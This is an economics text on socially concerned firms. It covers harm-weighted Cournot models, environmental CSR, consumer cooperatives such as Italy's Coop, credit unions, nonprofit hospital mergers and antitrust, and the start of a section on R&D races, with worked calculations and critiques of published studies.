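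## Valuing benefits and counting harms

So far, every concerned firm has wanted more people to have its product. Many companies that call themselves responsible instead want to reduce a harm, such as the pollution from their own factories. A firm can have both concerns, as when a power company values its customers' access to cheap electricity but also counts the damage from each tonne of coal it burns. The first concern pushes it to produce more and the second to produce less, so it could compete more or less aggressively than a profit-seeking firm.

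### One objective with two terms

Suppose firm 1 maximises

V = profit + θ × consumer surplus − k × q₁.

Here k is the harm from each unit of the firm's output, multiplied by the weight the firm gives that harm. If a unit does harm worth 0.5 and the firm counts harm at a fifth of its value, k is 0.1. Firm 2 maximizes only profit, and the price is again 1 − Q.

In effect, firm 1 charges itself k for every unit it makes. It expands until

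price + θ × (q₁ + q₂) − k = q₁.

Combining this with firm 2's best response, (1 − q₁)/2, gives

q₁ = (1 + θ − 2k) / (3 − θ).

The output formula in *On the evolutionary interplay between environmental CSR and emission tax* (Iannucci and Tampieri, 2023) reduces to this one when there are two firms and no tax.

A profit-seeker in firm 1's place would sell 1/3. Firm 1 sells more only if k is below 2θ/3. This is because two thirds of the consumers on the line buy at the Cournot outcome, and an extra unit lowers the price for all of them, which firm 1 values at θ × 2/3. With θ = 0.3, the threshold is k = 0.2 (own calculation).

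| k (with θ = 0.3) | Firm 1's output | Rival's output | Price | Firm 1's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.481 | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 0.407 | 0.296 | 0.296 | 0.121 | 0.088 |
| 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 0.3 | 0.259 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.096 | 0.137 |

Counting harm lowers firm 1's profit here because a weight of 0.3 on consumers is already close to the most profitable one. If a firm's weight on consumers is well above that level, counting harm can raise its profit. With θ = 0.8, setting k = 0.35 lowers the firm's output from 0.818 to 0.5 and raises its profit from 0.074 to 0.125 (own calculation).

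The size of the market matters too, because the harm per unit stays the same while the gain from a lower price grows with the number of buyers. If the keenest buyer would pay 1.5 instead of 1, a firm with θ = 0.3 outproduces an ordinary firm until k reaches 0.3 (own calculation). This is why the published results for polluting industries require a large enough market. Lambertini and Tampieri find that the concerned firm then earns more than its profit-seeking rivals, even when the government sets the socially optimal tax on pollution.

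*CSR in an Asymmetric Duopoly with Environmental Externalities* (Lambertini, Palestini and Tampieri, 2014) models pollution that builds up over time and slowly decays. The concerned firm's long-run output follows the formula above, with k equal to the weighted yearly harm from a unit's pollution divided by the sum of the discount rate and the rate of decay. If both rates are 5% a year, the firm counts ten times the first year's harm (own calculation). The firm therefore holds back most when it is patient and the pollution is long-lived. In a large market the concerned firm sells more and earns more than its rival, and in a small market it sells less and earns less. In a market of intermediate size it sells more but earns less, because it alone pays for research into cleaner production.

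### Where the lost output goes

At k = 0.3, firm 1 sells 0.074 less than an ordinary firm would, and its rival sells 0.037 more because the higher price makes extra sales worthwhile. If both products do equal harm per unit, total harm falls by only half as much as it would if the rival's sales stayed the same, and firm 1 earns about 14% less than the Cournot profit (own calculation).

The more rivals there are, the more of a restrained firm's forgone output they replace. Nine profit-seeking rivals together replace 90% of it. Restraint can even increase total harm if the rivals' products are more harmful. In the duopoly, this happens if a unit of the rival's product does more than twice as much harm as a unit of firm 1's (own calculation).

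How much of a firm's cut in output a rival replaces also depends on how similar their products are. In an example by Borsenberger and colleagues with two parcel companies, a rival's sales affect a firm's price half as much as the firm's own sales do. When one company starts counting part of the social cost of its emissions, it cuts its output from 9.20 to 8.43. Its rival expands from 9.20 to 9.39, replacing about a quarter of the cut.

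The main reason for firms to hold back jointly is that a rival replaces part of any cut one firm makes alone. If firm 2 matched firm 1's cut of 0.074 instead of replacing half of it, total harm would fall by 0.148, four times as much as firm 1 achieves alone. Each firm would also earn 0.125, more than the Cournot 0.111 (own calculation). The extra profit comes from buyers, who would pay nearly the monopoly price, so such an agreement needs watching even if its purpose is sincere. Each firm would also have a reason to break the agreement.

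### When restraint spreads

A firm's restraint sometimes leads its rivals to hold back too. This can happen in Breton and colleagues' model, where buyers pay extra for a product whose maker counts harm. If only one firm counts harm, its rival expands, but total output still falls and both firms' prices rise.

If the premium is large enough, the two firms' restraint levels become strategic complements, meaning that more restraint by one leads the other to choose more. A firm earns its premium on every unit it sells, and it sells more when its rival holds back, so the rival's restraint makes the premium worth more. Both firms then choose more restraint than they would against a profit-seeker, and both earn more than if neither had any. For two nearly identical products, the price buyers will pay has to rise by more than 25 cents for each dollar of harm per unit that a firm counts. For products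 as different as the parcel companies', about 6 cents is enough (own calculation from Breton and colleagues' condition). Below the threshold, neither firm adopts any restraint. Breton and colleagues assume that buyers know how much weight each firm gives to harm, which they call a strong assumption, since buyers can't see it in the product.

Price competition also helps a restrained firm, but it does less for the people harmed. In the coffee-like market of the previous section, suppose firm 1 sets k at 0.05 and gives no weight to consumer surplus. It raises its price from 0.333 to 0.36, its rival responds by raising its own to 0.34, and both earn slightly more. Because the rival raises its price by less, some customers switch to it, and its extra sales replace 29% of those firm 1 gives up. If the firms chose quantities instead, the rival would replace 25% (own calculation).

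Firms can also copy each other's technology. Lambertini and Tampieri (2011) report in *Corporate Social Responsibility in a Mixed Oligopoly* that one concerned firm may induce the others to invest in green technology. Such investment would be worth more than a cut in output, because a rival with cleaner production does less harm per unit, however much it sells.

### Cleaning up instead of cutting back

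So far k has been fixed, but a factory can change it by fitting a filter. In Iannucci and Tampieri's models, a firm's emissions equal its output minus the amount it removes. Responsible firms give weight to consumer surplus and to their own emissions. Over time, firms adopt whichever objective earns more.

In a model with an emission tax, responsible firms pollute more than firms that seek only profit at every tax rate simulated. Responsible firms remove more of their emissions, but their concern for consumers also leads them to produce more, and the pollution from the extra output exceeds the extra removal. Environmental damage is greatest when there is no tax. A tax leads all firms to remove emissions, and it also reduces the share of responsible firms. In the simulation, welfare is highest when about 80% of firms seek only profit.

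Iannucci and Tampieri conclude that a small share of responsible firms is valuable because it puts competitive pressure on the rest to clean up. Their equations make this doubtful, because a profit-seeker's clean-up depends only on the tax rate and the cost of cleaning, not on how many responsible firms it faces. It seems more likely that the tax causes most of the clean-up and that a small share of responsible firms happens to survive at the best tax rate.

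In the same economists' model of tradable permits, by contrast, responsible firms always emit less than profit-seekers. Firms in this model, by Iannucci and Tampieri, must buy a permit for each unit of emissions, and cleaning up costs a quarter as much as in the tax example. With the weights they use, and before any permits, a responsible firm sells 0.420 units to a profit-seeker's 0.290 and removes 0.14 units of emissions, so it emits 0.280, slightly less than its rival (own calculation from their formulas). A firm can therefore produce more than its rival and still pollute less, if filters are cheap enough.

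A lenient permit scheme raises the share of responsible firms because they need fewer permits, but tightening it lowers their share again. When permits become expensive, a firm that also charges itself for its emissions has trouble competing, and at the tightest cap in the simulation only profit-seekers are left. If a responsible firm puts no weight on consumer surplus, it can't survive in this model, because counting harm costs it money and no premium or extra market share makes up for the loss.

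### Harm to people who aren't customers

Buyers already take some harms into account. A smoker who knows the risks will pay less for cigarettes, so the demand curve and consumer surplus reflect the harm the smoker expects. A firm that subtracted this harm from consumer surplus would count it twice. The same problem arises in Borsenberger and colleagues' model, where buyers dislike pollution. These buyers act as if each unit of emissions did 0.2 of harm, when the full harm to society is 1. The responsible firm counts another 0.3, and Borsenberger and colleagues limit the firm's concern so that it and its buyers together never count more than the full harm.

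Demand doesn't reflect harm to outsiders, such as people downwind of a factory, so a firm that values only consumer surplus will ignore that harm and produce too much. Giving outsiders' harm the same weight as consumers' gains doesn't always solve the problem. In the linear market, if a unit does harm h and the firm applies θ to both, k is θ × h, and the firm outproduces an ordinary one whenever h is below 2/3. But at the Cournot outcome, the next buyer values the good at only 1/3. If h is 0.5, the firm therefore expands even though each extra unit does more harm than good (own calculation).

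The mistake arises because the measure of benefit counts what buyers save at the rival's expense as a gain. This bias does good when the product harms nobody, because a duopoly sells too little, but it can leave society worse off overall when the product harms outsiders.

Counting harm can also reduce welfare. In the example of Borsenberger and colleagues, when one firm counts part of the social cost of emissions, total emissions fall from 90.2 to 86.1, but welfare also falls, from 224.3 to 221.9. This is because, with only two sellers, each already produces 9.20, less than the socially best output of 12.83. A firm that maximises everyone's welfare instead expands to 15.42. This raises emissions to 106.9 and welfare to 235.7, but the firm gives up nearly all its profit. The product in this example has large benefits compared with its harm. With a more harmful product, the best policy would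 be to cut back.

### Own harm and the whole industry's harm

In most of the models, a responsible firm counts only the harm it does itself, not the harm done by everyone. Iannucci and Tampieri defend this by saying that a firm controls only its own production. That defense is a little odd in models where a firm's output changes what its rivals produce.

If each unit does the same harm and firms choose quantities at the same time, a firm produces the same output whether it counts only its own harm or both firms' harm. Firm 1 takes firm 2's output as fixed, so adding firm 2's harm to its objective subtracts a constant. Lambertini and colleagues include both firms' pollution in the objective, but their formula would be the same if they included only the firm's own.

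Once a firm can commit to its output and foresee its rival's response, its output depends on whether it counts only its own harm or the whole industry's. When θ = 0.3, k = 0.3 and firm 1 moves first, it sells 0.297 if it counts only its own harm. It sells 0.459 if it counts the industry's (own calculation), because firm 2 would replace half of any output it gave up, so each unit it sells adds only half its harm to the total. A company that defends a harmful product with "someone else would sell it anyway" is therefore half right in this market. It would be fully right only if rivals replaced everything it gave up, and even nine rivals wouldn't. People who hold a firm responsible for what it does, but not for how others respond, would reject even the partial defence.

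The opposite happens when each additional unit of total output does more damage than the last. Let damage be half the square of output, and suppose firm 1 gives no weight to consumer surplus and chooses its output at the same time as firm 2. If firm 1 counts only the damage its own output would do alone, it sells 0.2. If it counts the whole industry's damage, it sells nothing, because its rival already produces so much that any further unit would do more damage than its price could justify (own calculation). Rivals that care less about damage produce more, so a firm that counts total damage cuts its own output most when it faces them.

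Borsenberger and colleagues work through a similar case, in which the firm that maximises welfare shuts down and leaves its rival with a monopoly. They report that welfare falls from 273.9 to 193.9 in one example, and suggest production quotas for purely strategic firms so that responsible ones can stay in business. But these welfare figures correspond to damage only a tenth as large as the damage on which the responsible firm bases its decision. If the larger damage is used for both the decision and the welfare figures, welfare is about −92 with two strategic firms and 51 after the responsible one leaves, so leaving is an improvement (own calculation from their numbers). As published, the example describes a firm that closes unnecessarily because it overestimates harm tenfold.

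### Uncertain harm

All of these models assume that firms know how much harm they do, but firms often don't. Uncertainty alone changes little for a firm that cares about the average outcome, because it treats a one in ten chance that each unit does harm worth 3 the same as a certain harm of 0.3.

Disagreement about harm matters more. Suppose both firms have θ = 0.3, but firm 1 estimates k at 0.1 and firm 2 at 0.3. Firm 1 sells 0.433 and earns 0.144, while firm 2 sells 0.233 and earns 0.078. Total output is 2/3, the same as if both firms had used the average estimate of 0.2 (own calculation). One firm's excessive optimism can therefore offset another's excessive caution in total output, but the optimistic firm earns nearly twice as much. If more profitable firms grow or attract imitators, estimates of harm across the industry will fall even if no one has learned anything new about the product.

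A cautious firm could wait until it knows more about the harm, but meanwhile its rival replaces half of the output it holds back. If the harm turns out to be small, the firm has given up profit to learn something it might have learned from its rival's sales. Waiting makes more sense when the harm is hard to reverse and the firm's own sales would add to it. Some harms don't fit the formula because they aren't proportional to anyone's output. For example, the chance of a catastrophe in a race to build a dangerous technology may depend on how careful the leading team is and how closely the others are following.

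## Consumer cooperatives and nonprofit hospitals as competitors

Firms don't publish their concern weights, but some have a legal form that is supposed to give them one. A consumer cooperative belongs to its customers, and a nonprofit hospital has no owners to pay. Both compete with for-profit companies, so economists can compare their prices with those companies' prices and study how rivals react to them.

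### A shop that belongs to its customers

The modern consumer cooperative dates from 1844, when the Rochdale Society of Equitable Pioneers began trading in England. Marini and Zevi (2011), in *'Just one of us'*, count about 3,200 such cooperatives in Europe, with some 25 million members. In the larger cooperatives, members elect representatives, who choose a board to supervise hired managers. Members usually receive a share of the profit in proportion to what they spent.

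Because of this refund, theorists treat a cooperative as a firm that gives no weight to its own profit. If a loaf costs one euro to supply and the shop charges 1.50, the member later gets 50 cents back and so has paid one euro. In Marini and Zevi's model, a cooperative acting for its members therefore sells until the buyer values the last unit at exactly the cooperative's average cost. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm note that the models of Mikami, of Marini and Zevi, and of Kopel and Marini all put full weight on consumer surplus and none on profit.

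With identical goods, the outcome is the same as at a concern weight of 1, and price equals cost. But shops differ in location and range, so the coffee-like market is a better guide. In that market, a profit-seeking firm facing a cooperative earns 0.082 instead of 0.16 if firms choose quantities, and 0.083 instead of 0.148 if they choose prices. Total welfare rises by 0.052 with quantity choice and 0.032 with price choice (own calculation from Marini and Zevi's formulas).

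A cooperative may not follow its members' interests, however. It has no outside shareholders to watch the managers, and nobody can buy the company and replace them. Cooperatives also have trouble raising capital, so even one that does follow its members' interests may charge more than cost to fund growth. Early leaders of the movement feared that large cooperatives would "degenerate" into ordinary businesses.

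### Italy's largest supermarket group

Duarte, Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2025), in *The Competitive Conduct of Consumer Cooperatives*, tested whether this had happened to Coop, Italy's largest supermarket group. They found no significant departure from profit maximisation. The figures below come from an earlier version of the study, a chapter with the same co-authors in Duarte Filho's *Essays on Firm Conduct* (2022).

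Coop is a network of cooperatives with a common brand and strategy. Each of its more than eight million members paid a fee of under $30 and has one vote. The largest cooperative's charter promises the best possible prices to members and non-members alike. But typically fewer than 1% of members attend meetings, and most of the cooperatives have rules that make it hard to challenge the sitting board. None of the major cooperatives paid profits back to members in the years studied, so members did not receive the refund in Marini and Zevi's model.

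Coop's stores were about 0.9% cheaper than comparable stores of other groups. That could reflect concern for shoppers, lower costs or tougher local competition. To separate these explanations, the researchers needed to know how much each store could have charged. They collected about 14,400 store observations from supermarkets in central and northern Italy, covering seven years between 2000 and 2013. About 2,700 of the observations included the price of a standard basket. From these data they estimated how readily shoppers switch stores, and found that a 1% price rise at the median store cuts its sales by about 7.4%.

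These estimates give the markup that would maximise profit in each store. In the model, a firm with a concern weight of θ adds only a fraction 1 − θ of that markup. A profit-seeking Coop would therefore charge noticeably more where it has few large rivals, while a Coop that priced at cost would charge more only where its costs were higher. The variation needed for the test comes partly from the number of rival stores of each size and partly from Coop's old political connections, which helped it open stores and kept some competitors out.

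The researchers compared concern weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. A weight of zero fitted the prices best, and the test rejected all the others, though it rejected 0.25 only narrowly. They also estimated the fraction of the markup directly and got 1.01, with a standard error of 0.07. That estimate is consistent with a concern weight of up to about 0.13 (own calculation), far below the full weight that theory gives a cooperative.

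They also looked for other ways in which Coop might be helping its customers:

- Its members-only deals took 0.9% off the cost of a basket, compared with 1.9% for the loyalty scheme of its competitor Esselunga.
- It did not build stores where property was unusually expensive, as it might have done to serve places that other chains avoided.
- Shoppers did not find its stores more attractive than those of its largest competitors.

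The test's weak point is that it assumes unobserved costs don't depend on local competition. If managers in less competitive markets let costs rise, prices would be higher there and the test would count the waste as markup. The higher prices would then reflect inefficiency rather than profit-seeking, and customers would be no better off. But Coop buys through the same purchasing groups as some of its competitors and often hires their managers, which is evidence against this explanation.

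The researchers then simulated what would have happened in 2013 if Coop had given weight to consumers.

| Coop's concern weight | Change in Coop's prices | Change in rivals' prices | Consumers' gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3.9% | −0.1% | €0.4 billion |
| 0.5 | −7.8% | −0.1% | €0.9 billion |
| 0.75 | −12.0% | −0.2% | €1.5 billion |
| 1 | −18.5% | −0.3% | €3.1 billion |

In the simulations, rivals cut their prices when Coop does, as expected when prices are strategic complements, but only slightly, because few shoppers in the model would change stores. The simulations don't account for stores opening or closing. Duarte Filho values Coop's tax breaks and its right to take members' deposits at about €315 million a year. Consumers would have gained that much if Coop had set prices with a concern weight of 0.22.

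### Credit unions and the banks next door

The evidence on credit unions is more favorable to the idea of a concerned firm. A credit union is a lender owned by its members, who save with it and borrow from it. U.S. credit unions had $1.63 trillion in loans outstanding in 2024.

Shahidinejad (2024), in *Consumer Finance Outcomes of Banking with Credit Unions*, finds that banking with a credit union leads to fewer late payments, higher credit scores and fewer bankruptcies. Because people who join credit unions may differ from those who use banks, he estimated the effect using the density of credit unions near a person's home, which affects whether that person joins one. Credit unions charge lower interest rates and are more patient with borrowers who fall behind. He concludes that they are not "for-profits in disguise".

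Banks reply that credit unions charge less because they pay no tax on their profits. But a tax on profit, like a gift of profit to charity, doesn't change the most profitable price, so the exemption can explain lower rates only if it makes each loan cheaper to provide. It might, because credit unions finance themselves from retained earnings, which build up faster when untaxed. Cheaper capital could therefore explain some of the gap in rates.

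Banks seem to charge less for loans where credit unions are strong. Feinberg (2001), in *The Competitive Role Of Credit Unions In Small Local Financial Services Markets*, used about 1,000 observations of bank loan rates and found lower rates on new-car loans where credit unions held a larger share of deposits. But this may be because credit unions do well in places where lending is cheap, rather than because they push bank rates down.

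Chen, Ramcharan and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Union Expansions*, got around this problem by studying a 2017 regulatory change that let federally chartered credit unions recruit members from wider areas and more groups. Competition increased most where these credit unions already had many branches, so the researchers compared banks there with banks elsewhere. Small community banks raised deposit rates and lowered loan rates, especially on mortgages. Large banks did not raise deposit rates to keep their deposits, and were more likely to close branches. Each additional federal credit union was associated with about 0.4 fewer banks per million people.

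Small banks thus behaved like the café that matches its neighbour's price. Large banks cut their presence, which is closer to the retreat in the Cournot model. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to large banks' higher costs of lending to local borrowers, whom they know less about. The study is good evidence on how banks react to a growing low-price competitor, but the new rule made credit unions larger without making them more socially concerned. A profit-seeking lender with equally low rates might have provoked the same reactions.

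Shahidinejad, Stillerman and van Rijn (2025) studied how credit unions react when banks become less competitive. In *Non-Profits, Competition, and Risk Segmentation in Consumer Lending Markets*, they used a 10% sample of American credit records to follow car loans after large bank mergers. Where a merger greatly increased concentration, banks raised their rates by 8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) relative to less affected markets, while credit unions cut theirs by 16.

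Concern alone can't produce that cut. In the coffee-like market, no concern weight between 0 and 1 makes a firm lower its price in response to a rival's increase (own calculation). Shahidinejad and colleagues attribute the cut to a change in who borrowed from credit unions. The borrowers who left banks for credit unions were relatively safe, so defaults fell at credit unions and rose at banks. Lending became cheaper for the credit unions, and they lowered their rates. The simple models of social concern leave out this shift in borrower risk.

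An established firm's reaction may also depend on how a cooperative uses its margin. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Grocery Co-Ops Fit into the Competitive Landscape* describes a model of a supermarket chain facing a new cooperative. The chain cuts prices sharply to keep out a cooperative that wants to sell as much as possible. It is more likely to tolerate one that charges more and spends the money on community projects, because that cooperative attracts only the most socially conscious shoppers. These predictions are only theoretical so far, but they fit the results for price competition.

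### Do nonprofit hospitals use their market power?

A nonprofit hospital may earn a surplus but can't pay it out to owners. Around 2000, about 60% of the roughly 5,000 community hospitals in the United States were nonprofits. Nonprofit status doesn't determine what a hospital charges. A board that wants to treat more poor patients for free could raise the money by charging insurers as much as they will pay.

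The question became urgent in the 1990s, when about a thousand hospital mergers took place. In 1990 a federal appeals court had upheld a ban on a merger in Rockford, Illinois, saying that nobody had produced evidence that nonprofits compete harder than other firms. The economist William Lynk offered such evidence in 1995. He compared hospital prices across California and found that nonprofits charged less where the market was more concentrated.

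The next year, Lynk's finding helped decide *FTC v. Butterworth*, in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to stop a merger of Butterworth and Blodgett, the two largest hospitals in Grand Rapids, Michigan. The court agreed that the merged hospital would have great market power but doubted that the hospital would use it. The judge also relied on the makeup of the hospitals' boards, which included local business leaders whose companies paid for health care. The hospitals promised to freeze their list prices for three years and to limit their margins. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1997. From the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, the antitrust agencies lost every hospital merger case they took to trial.

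The research behind the ruling did not hold up well. In 1999 David Dranove and Richard Ludwick reworked Lynk's analysis with different statistical choices and no longer found his reassuring result. That year Emmett Keeler, Glenn Melnick and Jack Zwanziger also published a study of Californian hospitals from 1986 to 1994. They found that the link between concentration and price had changed steadily, until prices were higher in less competitive areas even at nonprofits. Hospitals had once competed for patients by offering doctors the best equipment and services, but insurers increasingly shopped for low prices. An analysis of the late 1980s could therefore have found little sign of a problem that was clear a few years later.

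All three studies related prices to concentration, which Duarte Filho considers an unreliable way to detect market power. A very good hospital may attract most local patients and also charge a lot, in which case concentration didn't cause the high price. *Competition among Hospitals* (Gaynor and Vogt, 2003) instead estimated how patients choose among hospitals, using Californian data from 1995. On average, a 1% price rise reduced a hospital's business by 4.85%. For an independent profit-seeking hospital, that implies a margin of about a fifth of the price (own calculation).

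Gaynor and Vogt found that nonprofit hospitals charged less than for-profit ones but had higher markups, because their patients were less willing to go elsewhere. Nonprofits also behaved as if treating a patient cost them less. Gaynor and Vogt also simulated a 1997 merger of two hospital chains. In the simulation, prices rose by up to 53% in San Luis Obispo County, where the merger created a near monopoly, and they would have risen almost as much if the chains had been nonprofits.

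In these models, a nonprofit hospital can care about its customers and still raise its price a lot when it loses its competitor. Suppose two hospitals compete on price in the coffee-like market. If both seek only profit, each charges 0.333, and a single owner of both would charge 0.5. If both have a concern weight of 0.25, they charge 0.273 as competitors and 0.429 after merging. The concerned hospitals charge less both before and after the merger, but the merger raises their price by 0.156, nearly as much as the 0.167 for profit-seekers (own calculation), so their lower prices, though evidence of concern, are a poor reason to allow it.

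A nonprofit hospital could still defend its market power by saying that the extra money pays for the care of the poor. Capps, Carlton and David (2020), in *Antitrust Treatment of Nonprofits*, tested this defence with Californian data from 2001 to 2011. They used three measures of charity care, two in dollars and one by volume of services, and also looked at unprofitable services. When competition fell, nonprofits were no more likely than for-profits to increase charity care or unprofitable services. The test covers only how hospitals respond to market power, so nonprofits could still provide more of both than for-profits in every market.

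Regulators and courts have since become harder to persuade. In 2007 the FTC ruled that a nonprofit hospital group north of Chicago had broken the law by buying a neighbouring hospital, after which prices rose. It gave the group's nonprofit status little weight. In 2012 a court blocked another merger in Rockford, where the nonprofit argument also failed. Still, as Abbott (2021) told a U.S. House committee, the FTC could not act against nonprofits outside merger cases. The Justice Department could, because the Sherman Act covers them.

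### Where a nonprofit's money may go

A nonprofit with market power and ordinary prices has to do something with its surplus. Prices alone don't show what.

A nonprofit hospital may treat more patients than a profit-seeker would. This fits well with Gaynor and Vogt's finding that nonprofits act as if they had lower costs, because a hospital that values each treatment at $500 beyond what it earns sets the same price as a profit-seeker whose cost per treatment is $500 lower. Tax exemption could produce the same pattern if it makes buildings and equipment cheaper. To distinguish the two explanations, economists would need good data on what each hospital spends to treat one more patient, which hospital accounts seldom give.

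A nonprofit hospital may also spend the money on quality, such as more nurses per patient or a specialist unit that loses money. Patients would benefit, but the hospital would look no better than a for-profit one in a study of prices. Consumer surplus in the models could include quality, but nearly all the results about rivals concern output or price. A rival might respond to better care by improving its own, as hospitals seem to have done before insurers began to shop around.

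Managers might instead want a larger or more famous institution. A manager who wants size for its own sake would expand much as a socially concerned one does, so rivals would see no difference. A manager who wants a new headquarters would charge the full market price and spend the surplus on the building. Such motives are hard to rule out at Coop, where members have little say.

Governance probably matters more than legal form. Duarte Filho mentions Dairy Farmers of America, a large cooperative accused by its own members of exploiting its power over them. But giving activists control also has risks. The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, led to 23 cooperative insurers, of which only a few remain. Many had inexperienced managers who set premiums too low to cover their costs. Social concern may have contributed to this, though young companies without social aims often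 misjudge their prices too.

### What happens when the objective changes

The credit union studies support the prediction that some member-owned firms charge less, but Coop shows that others don't. Banks' reactions suggest that rivals can match a low-price competitor or retreat from it. None of these studies tests the central claim about socially concerned firms, that they can earn more than they would as profit-seekers. Testing it requires comparing the same firm with and without its concern.

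The closest natural experiment is a nonprofit's conversion into a company with shareholders, because its objective may change at once while its staff and customers stay much the same at first. Duarte Filho cites a 2019 study by Leemore Dafny of a nonprofit health insurer that converted and whose premiums then rose significantly. The rise is consistent with the insurer giving less weight to its customers' interests after the conversion than before.

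A test of the Cournot result would also have to track rivals' output and the converting firm's profit. If social concern had been raising the firm's profit, rivals should expand after it converts, and its profit should then fall. The timing of conversions complicates the test, because firms choose when to convert. A firm whose managers had already shifted towards pursuing profit would change little after the legal conversion, and one that converted to raise money for expansion might grow for that reason alone.

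## Socially concerned firms in research and innovation races

In some models of research competition, firms use research to steadily lower their production costs, and in others they race for a single discovery that only one of them can own. A socially concerned firm does well in the cost-cutting models because its rival cuts back, as in Cournot competition. In a race the rival often speeds up instead, and the firm's concern then lowers its profit.

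### Cutting costs before selling

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (D'Aspremont and Jacquemin 1988) introduced the standard model of cost-cutting research. Two firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. Suppose each unit costs 0.3 to make and the price is 1.3 − Q, so without research each firm sells 1/3 and earns 1/9, as before. A firm that spends 2x² on research lowers its unit cost by x, so each further cut costs more than the last.

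Two profit-seeking firms then each cut their unit cost by 0.125, sell 0.375 units and earn 0.109. The table shows both firms' profits, with firm 1's first, depending on which firms do research (own calculation from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's formulas).

| | Firm 2 does no research | Firm 2 does research |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 does no research | 0.111, 0.111 | 0.082, 0.143 |
| Firm 1 does research | 0.143, 0.082 | 0.109, 0.109 |

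Each firm earns more by doing research whatever the other does, yet when both do it, they earn slightly less than if neither did. This is another prisoner's dilemma. Lower costs lead a firm to sell more and its rival to sell less, so each firm does more research than its own savings would justify. If both ignored the effect on the rival, each would cut its cost by only 0.091 and earn 0.116, which is more than without research (own calculation). Buyers gain from the extra research. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin find that even more research, along with more output, would be best for society.

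Buccella, Fanti and Gori (2021), in *R&D innovation with socially responsible firms*, assume that both firms put the same weight on social concern. They find that this concern raises both research and output. When the weight is low, the firms face a dilemma in which both do research although both would prefer that neither did. If the weight is high enough, both firms prefer the outcome in which both do research. The weight needed to remove the dilemma is highest when research is cheap, because firms then overinvest the most.

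They use "prefer" to mean that V is higher. In the example, V rises with research once the weight exceeds about 0.045, but profit still falls (own calculation from their model).

| θ of both firms | Cost cut by each firm | Profit if both do research | Profit if neither does | V if both do research | V if neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.109 | 0.111 | 0.109 | 0.111 |
| 0.1 | 0.126 | 0.098 | 0.102 | 0.130 | 0.128 |
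| 0.3 | 0.132 | 0.054 | 0.069 | 0.188 | 0.174 |

In the model, when research benefits only the firm that does it, profits are lower if both firms do research than if neither does, at every concern weight (own calculation). Owners who adopted the weight to make money are therefore still caught in the dilemma, while owners who really value what buyers gain are not.

The table also shows that shared concern adds little to research. At a weight of 0.3, each firm sells about a quarter more than a profit-seeking firm would but cuts its costs only 5% further. A firm that sells more has more to gain from cheaper production. But a concerned firm gains less from making its rival sell less, because the rival's customers then pay more, and a concerned rival reduces its sales less anyway.

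The results differ when only one firm is concerned. If firm 1 has a weight of 1/3 and firm 2 has none, firm 1 cuts its unit cost by 0.188 and firm 2 by only 0.070. Firm 1 earns 0.142 and firm 2 earns 0.040, compared with 0.125 and 0.063 without research. Research therefore raises firm 1's profit from twice its rival's to about three and a half times (own calculation). Because firm 1 sells more units, it gains more from each cut in unit cost, and its lower cost then leads it to sell even more.

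### When research leaks

Some of what a firm learns reaches its rivals without payment, through published papers, departing staff or the product itself. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin call this a spillover and measure it with β, the share of a firm's cost cut that its rival gets for free. In the market used here, firm 1's output is

q₁ = [1 + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3.

The last term is the effect of the rival's research. If β is below 1/2, little of firm 2's research leaks to firm 1, so it mainly makes firm 2 a stronger competitor. Firm 1 then sells less and has less reason to do research of its own, which makes research levels strategic substitutes. If β is above 1/2, firm 2's research lowers firm 1's costs enough for firm 1 to sell more, so research by one firm encourages research by the other and research levels are strategic complements (own calculation from their profit formula).

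Spillovers also affect whether firms do more or less research when they plan it together. With no spillover, two firms that coordinate research but still compete for customers each cut costs by 0.059, compared with 0.125 when they plan separately, because they stop trying to outdo each other. With full spillover, each cuts costs by 0.143 rather than 0.063, because it takes into account how its research benefits the other (own calculation from the same formulas).

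Leal, García and Lee (2019), in *Sequencing R&D decisions with a consumer-friendly firm and spillovers*, put one concerned firm into this kind of market. Its owner, who wants only profit, first sets the manager's concern weight. The manager and a profit-seeking rival then choose their research, and finally their output. Each firm's unit cost rises as it produces more.

When the two firms choose research at the same time, the concerned firm always does more research and sells more than its rival. It earns more only if the spillover β is below about 0.82. Above that, the rival gets most of the benefit of the concerned firm's research without paying for it. The owner still gains from the concern, since they could have chosen a weight of zero but chose a positive one at every level of spillover. So the concerned firm can earn less than its rival and still be better off than it would be without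 the concern. This is the reverse of the Cournot duopoly, where a strongly concerned firm earns more than its rival but is worse off than it would be without the concern.

The results also depend on which firm moves first. If the profit-seeker does its research first, the concerned firm always earns the higher profit, although it does less research than its rival when β is above about 0.66. If the concerned firm goes first, it earns the higher profit only when β is below about 0.53, and its owner drops the concern altogether when β is above about 0.74. When Leal and colleagues let the firms choose when to move, the firms choose research at the same time if β is below about 0.22 and one after the other if it is above about 0.26.

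Profit-seeking firms face a similar temptation to wait. *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility with Spillover Effect in Innovation* (Xu, 2020) studies two such firms whose altruistic buyers will pay more for a responsible product. The first firm to develop one makes it cheaper for the other to follow, so the potential leader may delay to keep its rival from learning from it. These results suggest that a concerned firm's research advantage is safest when rivals can't learn from its work.

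### A race with one prize

A cost cut of 0.1 is useful to a firm even if its rival has made the same cut. But a firm that discovers a drug already under patent may get nothing. Economists model this second kind of competition as a winner-take-all race.

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, analysed a race to innovate first, and Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, reworked it with different assumptions about costs. Each firm chooses an arrival rate h, which is its chance of success per unit of time. A firm working alone with h = 0.5 a year would succeed after two years on average and would have a 39% chance of succeeding in the first year. If two firms each have h = 0.5, the first success comes after one year on average, and each firm is equally likely to be first.

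In Lee and Wilde's version, a firm pays a flow cost of c(h) a year until some firm succeeds, plus a fixed sum at the start that doesn't affect its speed. The flow cost rises more and more steeply as the firm's speed, h, increases. Firms also discount the future at a rate r, so with r = 0.05 a payment a year away is worth about 5% less than the same payment today.

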